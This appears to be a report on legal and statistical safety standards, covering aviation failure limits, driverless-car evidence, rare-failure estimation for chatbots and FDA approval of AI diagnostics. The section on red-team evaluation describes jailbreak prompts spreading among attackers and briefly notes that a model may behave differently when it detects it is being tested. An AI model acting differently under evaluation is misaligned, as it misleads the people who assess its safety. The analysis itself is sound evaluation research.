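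The last two are safe harbours, meaning that a company avoids liability if it meets stated conditions. They give a company the most certainty before it launches a product, but they leave other people unprotected if the code is wrong or out of date. Workers in *Baker* lost some of their hearing at noise levels the 1972 code allowed, and many had no claim for those years. AI methods change faster than factory noise does, so a safe harbour for AI would need an expiry date or frequent revision.

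Platforms in Australia may have less certainty at first. According to *Digital duty of care* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mallesons, the September draft of the country's new duty would have replaced the existing industry codes and standards. Platforms would then need new guidance to know what reasonable steps involve.

### Judging a decision after the accident

Asquith said in *Edwards* that the owner must weigh risk against cost "at a point of time anterior to the accident". Judges and juries may find that hard because they know what happened next. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 by asking volunteers about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Among those who judged the decision in advance, 24% thought the risk justified the precaution, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had followed thought the city had been negligent not to take it.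 Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

The experiment used volunteers and a short invented case, so the effect in a real trial could be smaller. But it suggests that telling a court to ignore the outcome isn't enough. Evidence of what the company could have foreseen is more useful. In *R v HTM* (2006), two road workers died when the lighting tower they were moving touched an overhead power line. The Court of Appeal held that their employer could present evidence that the accident was not foreseeable to help show that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

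The best evidence is a record made when the company took its decisions, because it can't have been adjusted to fit the accident. It should set out which risks the company considered, which measures it rejected and why, what its estimates were based on, and what would make it reconsider. A vague entry such as "risk assessed as low" would be little help. Honest records can also hurt a company, since they may show that an engineer asked for a safeguard and a manager refused to pay for it. Where the company bears the burden of proof, advising it to write less down is still poor advice, though some lawyers might prefer that.

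### When caution harms other people

Suppose a bank earns £50 a year from a small charity's account and thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the account will lead to a £1 million penalty. The expected penalty is £100 a year, so the bank does better by closing the account, even though the charity is almost certainly innocent. This practice is called de-risking. It costs the bank little, but the charity may be unable to pay its staff.

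British banks closed about 45,000 accounts in 2016–17 and more than 343,000 in 2021–22, according to FCA figures released under freedom of information law. Some of those customers were probably criminals, so the rise doesn't show how much of the banks' caution was excessive. FATF objected in 2014 to banks "cutting loose" whole classes of customer without considering the risk each customer posed. In 2025 it revised its standards to put more emphasis on proportionate checks and have supervisors discourage excessive ones.

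A safe harbour would reduce the bank's fear of a penalty, but it would not make the charity's account more profitable. Excessive caution also needs to have consequences for the bank. Since April 2026, British banks have generally had to give 90 days' notice before closing a newly opened account, and a specific reason that the customer can dispute. There are exceptions for suspected crime.

Online platforms have a similar incentive to delete lawful posts, because a deletion harms the user more than the platform. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their removals, handle complaints and restore posts they were wrong to remove. Large platforms must also consider freedom of expression when they choose measures under Article 35. But a user has little reason to spend weeks appealing a removal, whereas the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for doing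 too little about harmful material.

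## Numerical failure limits and what testing can show

A company that must take "reasonable steps" can disagree with its regulator about how much safety is enough. Some regimes leave less room for disagreement by setting a numerical limit on failures. The best-known example is in civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test a system for that long, so regulators have had to decide what other evidence to accept.

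### One in a billion flight hours

US rules for large aircraft require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US aviation regulator, gives a number for each such phrase:

| Effect of the failure | Wording | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major: physical distress to passengers, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
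| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

The figures go back to the standards for Concorde. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the strictest one is derived. The overall aim is less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each failure may occur at only a hundredth of that rate.

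Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that just met the limit would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems.

The FAA says that meeting the figure provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. If experience suggests that a catastrophic failure can happen, the design does not comply, even if the calculation is favourable. The manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

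Engineers reach such low figures by multiplying probabilities they can measure. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present no more than a thousandth of the time, and it leads to disaster only if a second part also breaks, which happens once in a million flight hours. The probability of disaster is therefore at most one in a billion per flight hour. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. It does not work for two computers running the same program, because a bug in one is also in the other.

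### What a clean test shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. So 300 trials without a failure support a limit of 1%, as in the earlier example of an age check tested on 300 children. A limit of one in a billion per hour needs about 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take 342,000 years for one system running continuously, or 342 years for a thousand. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

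As with the age check, the 95% means that a system over the limit would pass a test this long at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. It is not the probability that the system meets the limit. To calculate that probability, an assessor also has to judge how likely it was, before the test, that the system met the limit.

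Littlewood and Strigini calculated how likely a system is to keep running without failure, assuming an assessor who starts with no opinion about its reliability. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of going another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

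NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion using conventional statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

They also considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to six programs from an earlier experiment and extended it to the required reliability. Finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Testing tends to find the common bugs first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In data that Littlewood and Strigini examined from a command and control system, increasing testing nearly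 twelvefold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only 16 days of testing. An emergency shutdown system, which rarely has to act, is closer to this than a flight control system that handles ten inputs a second.

Computers have since become much faster, and looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that simulation had made far longer tests possible. But they added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, though other writers often credited them with one. The limit depends on the system, the evidence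 and the budget.

### Rigour of development instead of a failure rate

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems because nobody can identify all the states they might enter. Manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", which means disciplined methods for preventing and finding mistakes. The main standard for software is DO-178C.

DO-178C assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect a failure could have. For the highest, Level A, developers must meet 71 objectives, 30 of which require an independent check. They must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The tests must also exercise the program's decisions thoroughly. For example, if the software raises the spoilers on landing only when the wheels are spinning and carrying weight, the testers must show that changing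 either condition alone changes the result.

A developer can meet all 71 objectives without knowing how often the software will fail. In Littlewood and Strigini's summary, the previous version of the standard required a very low failure rate, stated that nobody could prove software had achieved it, and then adopted "some other, insufficient method of certification". They reported that some people called this a caricature. But according to *Design for Validation*, a paper on designing systems that can be checked rigorously, an official at the UK's Civil Aviation Authority acknowledged that it could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had approved.

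The best argument for the aviation method is its record. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats a claim that no recorded commercial aircraft crash was due to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. The claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In 2018 and 2019, 346 people died in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. Development assurance is good at showing that code matches its requirements and much weaker at showing that the requirements are right. This weakness is serious for a general-purpose AI model, which has no detailed list of requirements to trace.

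IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in places such as factories and chemical plants, also combines numbers with prescribed methods. Designers choose one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how much the safety system must reduce the risk. Each level limits the probability of failure per demand for systems that act only when needed, and the hourly failure rate for systems in constant use. The table shows these limits and roughly how much failure-free testing would support each with 95% confidence.

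| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 30 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 300 | Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Below 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

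A developer does not have to run these tests on its software. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out that the numbers apply only to random hardware faults, such as a worn-out relay. IEC 61508 treats every software fault as a design mistake and prescribes stricter development methods at higher levels. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagreed about what reliability a developer could claim from following those methods.

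The methods were written for conventional code, so they don't fit machine learning well. Adler and Klaes considered writing an equivalent list for AI but doubted that AI could meet the numerical limits. They put the error rate of models on common classification tasks between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. Even the lowest of those rates would be ten times the SIL 4 limit. A designer can still use such a model if a simpler device provides the protection, such as a light barrier that stops the machine.

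### What earlier evidence can add

A company usually has some evidence before testing starts. It may have built similar products, reviewed the design or proved mathematically that parts of the code are correct. Littlewood and Strigini examined how much such evidence could shorten the test and concluded that it would not help much.

A good track record provides only limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded in all of its n previous uses, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92%. The remaining 8% chance of missing the target is far too high for a flight control system, and even that figure rests on the favourable assumption that the new project is just like the old ones.

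Backup programs written by separate teams are also less useful than they seem. In experiments, such programs tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 runs will therefore fail together more often than once in 100 million runs, the rate if their failures were independent.

Later researchers developed a more careful way to use partial knowledge, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with it. Suppose a company must show that its system fails in at most 1 in 1,000 trials. Design reviews have already made the assessors 90% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. At worst, the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if they are right and just over 1 in 1,000 if they are wrong. The odds that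 they are right start at 9 to 1, and n clean trials improve them:

odds after testing = 9 × (0.9999/0.999)ⁿ

95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 830 clean trials instead of 3,000. If the assessors had been only 50% confident after the reviews, they would need about 3,300.

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), fairly high prior confidence could reduce the testing that automated vehicles need to a feasible amount. But much of the assurance would then come from that prior confidence, so a regulator should examine the reasons for it as closely as the test results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that assessors might expect a simple protection system to be free of faults, but cannot expect this of vehicle software, because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

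### Driverless cars and the careful human

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, applied the 3/n rule to cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the rate for driverless cars was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

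Since then, companies have collected much of this evidence by carrying paying passengers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. By its own figures, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. An earlier study by its researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, estimated an 85% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. The interval was wide because serious crashes are rare. The comparison also depends on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported.

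The same mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. Even if nobody had died in those 127 million miles, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the recent US average. A regulator could reasonably conclude that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries, but it would have to infer from the injury data that they also cause fewer deaths.

The quality of the records also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider software that can step in when a car is about to do something dangerous, but may intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. They show that if the log doesn't record which kind of mistake occurred, even a cautious analysis can dangerously overstate the software's reliability. It can also be hard to establish whether an intervention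 was needed. If the car brakes and nothing happens, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it by simulation.

Some lawmakers have based their safety standard on human drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to improve road safety overall. The government has said it plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

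A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. No one collects separate crash statistics for careful drivers, so a comparison with average human performance, such as Waymo's, cannot show whether a vehicle meets the British standard. The standard's wording also resembles the test for careless driving, which courts use to judge how someone drove on a particular occasion. A vehicle could crash much less often than people do and still make mistakes that no careful person would. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless Cruise car made such a mistake after hitting a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

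International rules take a similar approach. UN Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane-keeping on motorways since 2021, prohibits the system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It includes models of a competent and careful driver to help determine which collisions are preventable. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving more generally, and its parent body plans to vote on it in June. The draft relies on a safety case, on-road monitoring and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, as well as tests.

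The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also include an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that a system meets this target would take 30 million hours without a death.

### A statistical certificate for AI

Levy and Perl make a two-stage proposal to apply aviation's numerical limits to AI. They object that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require developers to assess risk but don't define an acceptable level in measurable terms.

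In the first, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions in which it applies, ε. For a car's emergency braking system, ε might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which engineers cannot set alone because it reflects a public decision to tolerate some accidents in exchange for mobility.

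In the second stage, the developer tests the system with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to its internal workings:

1. Take an image that the system classifies correctly, such as one of a pedestrian, and make many slightly altered copies.
2. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the system gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check that these scores follow a bell curve, transforming them if necessary, and use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
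4. Repeat this for many images, average the results, and add a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the resulting upper bound is no higher than δ. Anyone can repeat the test, which makes the certificate easier to challenge than a file of process documents.

Separating the public decision from the measurement is a good idea, but the measurement cannot support the limit that Levy and Perl use in their example, one failure in a billion hours. The margin in step 4 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For 99% confidence and a margin of t, the number of images needed is:

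n = ln(100) / (2t²)

A margin of 1% requires about 23,000 images, which is easy. A margin of one in a billion requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years at a million images a second. Levy and Perl say that a developer can calculate the number of images in advance, but they do not give it. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and report no measurements from it.

The assumption that scores follow a bell curve is another weak point. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand samples contain almost nothing that far out. The scores could therefore pass the check in step 3 and still differ considerably from a bell curve at the extremes. In the validation that Levy and Perl cite, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact answers for small networks. That is impressive if the acceptable failure rate is 5%, but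 an error of one percentage point is 10 million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

Two problems would remain even with unlimited computing. First, the test starts only from images that the system already classifies correctly, so a detector that missed one pedestrian in 20 outright could still get a perfect score for stability. Second, the limit is per hour, but the test measures failures per image. At ten images a second, a limit of one in a billion per hour would mean about 3 in 100 trillion per image if every error mattered. One bad image may not matter in practice if the next is right, but the developer would have to show that.

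Levy and Perl acknowledge several limits. The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside ε, and random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The bell-curve assumption often fails when RoMA tests language models on text with typing errors. RoMA was still accurate to within 0.17 percentage points in one such comparison, but a developer could not offer its formal guarantee when the assumption fails. For now, the method looks most useful for image systems and for failure limits of about 1 in 100.

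### Estimating failures that tests have not shown

Testers usually assess a chatbot by trying a list of harmful requests on it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result on such a list shows. If none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public list, produces a harmful answer, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.6% on the harm rate. This is good evidence against a rate of 1%, but it hardly distinguishes a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000, because the safer model would produce a clean result only 1.3 times as often.

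Rates that low matter when a model has many users, as with the image generator that produced ten explicit images a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in the same way, and notes that the result depends on what counts as a failure, such as whether to include harmless answers to prompts the model should have refused.

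Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test prompt by measuring its probability of producing a harmful answer. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They then look at how the highest probability among the prompts grows as the number of prompts increases. According to their forecasting model, the logarithm of this highest probability shrinks towards zero by the same factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold.

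Suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third with a tenfold increase in prompts. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will succeed about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. The developer can therefore expect failures at launch even though no test prompt came close to working reliably.

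Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but too rough to show compliance with a limit unless the forecast is far below it. In their tests of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. It is also sensitive to the choice of test prompts, because it extrapolates from only the ten highest probabilities.

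Other researchers estimate how often rare failures occur by making them more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes building an unsafe version of a model, collecting its harmful answers, and working out how likely the original model is to give the same ones. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's failure rate is about one in a million. The estimate will be too low if the original fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does.

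Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without using a second one, and keep shifting effort towards partial answers that look likely to turn harmful. The choice of method can matter for compliance. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found through experiments on small models that some methods tend to overestimate the risk, which is preferable when an underestimate would do more damage.

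### Attackers, new inputs and updates

All these calculations assume that future use will resemble the test, and the 3/n rule also requires independent trials. The first assumption is less likely to hold for an AI model than for a bearing, because some users deliberately search for prompts that make the model fail and share what they find.

Suppose a developer has correctly established that ordinary prompts cause a harmful answer once in a million queries. With 10 million queries, it should expect ten failures. Then someone publishes a prompt that produces a harmful answer half the time, and 1% of queries use it. The developer should now expect about 50,000 failures per 10 million queries, although the model has not changed and the original test was accurate. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's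 answers.

Developers can test against attackers too, but the number of prompts then doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Kaur imagines a team of testers who would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. Suppose instead that developers use a list of fixed prompts that cause harm once in 1,000 tries on an unsafe model and half as often on a safe one. They would need to run about 4,400 prompts without causing harm to get as much evidence. The team's success rates are hard to know because nobody has a large collection of models already known to be safe or unsafe.

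Even without attackers, test prompts are seldom independent. A developer might write 100 templates and vary the wording of each to make 10,000 prompts. If the model responds in the same way to every version of a template, the developer has in effect run only 100 trials, and a test with no failures supports a failure limit of 3% instead of 0.03%. If small changes in wording matter, a pass on one version is weaker evidence about the others. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and more prompts of the same kind would not correct for that.

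The mix of ordinary users changes as well. A model tested on office workers' questions may later answer teenagers or control other software. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to use a program's reliability in one setting to work out its reliability in another. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on statistical certificates for AI agents, makes a similar point about assumptions that audits do not test, and says the main danger is that people will treat such certificates as unconditional safety claims.

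Strictly, a developer has to start testing again after an update, because the earlier failure-free trials were of a different system. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even a bug fix can introduce a worse bug, and that the only way to be confident in the fix seemed to be another long run without failures. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update. Automated testing makes that practical when the limit is 1 in 100, but a company that updates its model every month could never complete a year-long test.

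Salako and Muhammad describe research on how evidence from one version of a vehicle's software can be reused for the next if the developer can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption is easier to justify for a replaced sensor than for a retrained AI model, because retraining can alter behaviour unintentionally.

Some research describes releasing vehicles in stages, so that safe operation on a small scale justifies a larger one. An AI developer could do the same with a new model by giving it to 1% of users first. This limits the damage if the tests were wrong, but the early users have to resemble the later ones, and attackers may wait for the full release. Staged release also offers little protection where a single failure would be a catastrophe.

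## Approval and audit: medical devices, high-risk AI and platforms

Even when a product tests well, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough. In the United States, a government agency decides for new medical devices. In the EU, the developer of a high-risk AI system often decides, and in other cases an outside certification body does. The largest online platforms must hire an auditor every year. The agency, developer, certification body and auditor must each reach a definite conclusion.

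### "Reasonable assurance" for medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides medical devices into three classes by risk. General rules, such as those on manufacturing quality, are enough for class I. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for each type. Class III devices, which include those that keep patients alive, need individual approval. In every class, the aim is "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective.

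Section 860.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness for medical devices. A device meets the safety standard if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended and receive adequate warnings. The evidence must also show that the device poses no "unreasonable risk" of illness or injury. A device meets the effectiveness standard if it will produce "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for.

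A device can therefore meet the standard even if it injures some patients and fails to help others. An implant could well pass if the surgery to fit it kills one patient in 100 but the illness would kill half of all patients without it. A device that seriously burns one user in 10,000 and has no proven benefit should fail, although it is far less dangerous.

The manufacturer has to supply evidence that its device is safe. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, isolated case reports and unsupported opinions do not count as such evidence, but the FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable.

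FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) notes that the law requires "reasonable" assurance, not absolute assurance. The agency decides how much uncertainty to accept case by case, considering how serious the illness is, how good the existing treatments are, how much uncertainty patients would tolerate, and whether the company can fill gaps in the evidence after launch.

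For some devices that meet an urgent need, the FDA lets the company collect part of the data after approval. The agency admits that this data collection can fail, because patients have little reason to join a study of a device they can already get. It can withdraw approval if the company doesn't deliver the data. For devices that treat very small groups of patients, the law doesn't require companies to show reasonable assurance of effectiveness, but the probable benefit must still outweigh the risk.

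### An eye test without a doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking its reading. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the disease is more than mild. If it is, the patient should see a specialist.

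Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the study behind the decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics, where staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training. For the ground truth, professional photographers took wider images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded them by majority vote. The researchers could fully analyse data from 819 participants.

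Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. The company set its targets for both before the trial, after discussing them with the FDA:

| | Level the trial had to rule out | Performance goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
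| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

These results are statistically adjusted. Before adjustment, the software correctly identified 173 of 198 people with the disease and 556 of 621 without it.

Both results exceeded their goals, but the trial did not prove that the software's sensitivity is above 85%, because the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. Software with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would catch at least 173 of 198 cases in about one trial in five. The trial did rule out a sensitivity of 75%, since software with that sensitivity would catch that many cases in fewer than one in 10,000 trials. It is therefore accurate to say that sensitivity was 87% in the study and is very probably above 80%.

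If the true sensitivity is 87%, researchers would need about 2,400 people with the disease to have a good chance of showing that sensitivity exceeds 85%. At the rate of disease in this study, that means about 10,000 participants, many more than the study had.

The trial's goals were fixed in advance, so the company could not choose a convenient pass mark after seeing the results. The company paid for the study, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the data were final. Abràmoff and colleagues also calculated that sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%, still high enough to rule out 75%, if every participant whom the expert readers couldn't grade had counted against the software.

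Trials in real clinics are worth the trouble because laboratory tests can overstate how well software performs. An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images, which means it missed about three in every 100 patients with the condition. In the clinic trial, the software missed 13 in every 100.

### Why the FDA accepted the misses

The software gave negative results to 25 people who had the disease. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics as *IDx-DR*, gives several reasons for accepting this. The disease usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch what an earlier one missed. The software also flagged every participant whose retinopathy had reached a more advanced grade. A false alarm leads only to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway.

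The care patients would otherwise receive also mattered. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes caught 33% to 73% of cases, as defined by the same grading scale.

The argument about later screenings is weaker than the rest. The device is useful because many patients skip their eye examinations, and a patient who gets a reassuring result may be even less likely to come back. The FDA addressed this in the label, which tells clinics to strongly encourage these patients to be tested again, but the trial did not show whether they would return.

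The FDA put IDx-DR in class II and wrote special controls for all later devices of its type. Their makers must measure sensitivity and specificity, give confidence intervals, test the device under realistic conditions and train its users. The 85% was a goal for one trial. The controls set no minimum sensitivity, so the maker of a competing product has to persuade the FDA that its own figures are good enough. One such product, AEYE-DS, had three trials with more than 1,200 patients, according to Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

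*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore. Its manufacturer says it is in more than 1,000 clinics. The manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. Accepting liability gives the company a financial reason to care about the 13% of cases the device misses, even though the FDA has accepted that miss rate.

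### Approving changes in advance

An update can make the evidence behind an authorisation out of date. The makers of IDx-DR agreed a protocol with the FDA that defined which changes were big enough to need a new submission.

The FDA has since developed this idea into the predetermined change control plan. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each.

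Suppose a company wants its eye software to work with a second camera. Its plan might commit it to photographing 500 more patients and releasing the update only if sensitivity is still above 80% with 95% confidence. If the update fails that test, the company may not release it under the plan. If the company also wants the software to detect glaucoma, it will need a new submission, because that changes what the device is for. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance includes a flowchart for telling such cases apart.

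This seems a sensible way to handle updates, because the FDA approves the test before anyone knows the result. But it works only for changes the company can foresee. A device built on another company's general-purpose model may change whenever the supplier updates the model, and the device maker may not know what has changed.

The FDA has not settled how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on them. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the evidence required would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that summarises a patient's notes would need less evidence than software that changes a drug dose by itself.

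The paper also suggests a "competency assessment" modelled loosely on the training of doctors. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the software would first be tested on benchmarks, and its performance would then be confirmed in clinical use. A medical examination samples a small part of what a doctor knows, and examiners trust it because people who can answer those questions can usually answer similar ones. That inference is less reliable for AI models, which limits the comparison with doctors.

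A model's supplier could file information about the model with the FDA for device makers to refer to. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

The paper poses 26 questions and, as Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target*, isn't even draft guidance. The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. MedTech Dive reports that a pilot called TEMPO lets some companies collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One of these companies provides telephone therapy with an AI voice.

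For narrower software, the FDA still works much as it did in 2018. On 30 November it published orders confirming class II status, with special controls, for two kinds of diagnostic and predictive software (The Priority Review, *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026*, 2026). One kind analyses images from a camera that the patient swallows.

### "Acceptable", "appropriate" and "best extent possible"

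The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of the FDA for most high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI safety components in certain products. The Act sets requirements in broad terms and leaves much of the judgement to the developer, which it calls the provider.

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues as long as the system is in use. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give users the information they need. The remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk, and Article 9 doesn't specify who judges it.

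Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured that accuracy. An employer choosing between two hiring tools can therefore compare their figures if both providers used the same measure.

Article 10 covers the data used to train and test a system. The European Commission's 2021 draft seemed to demand perfection, requiring data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Legislators relaxed this in the final version, which requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose.

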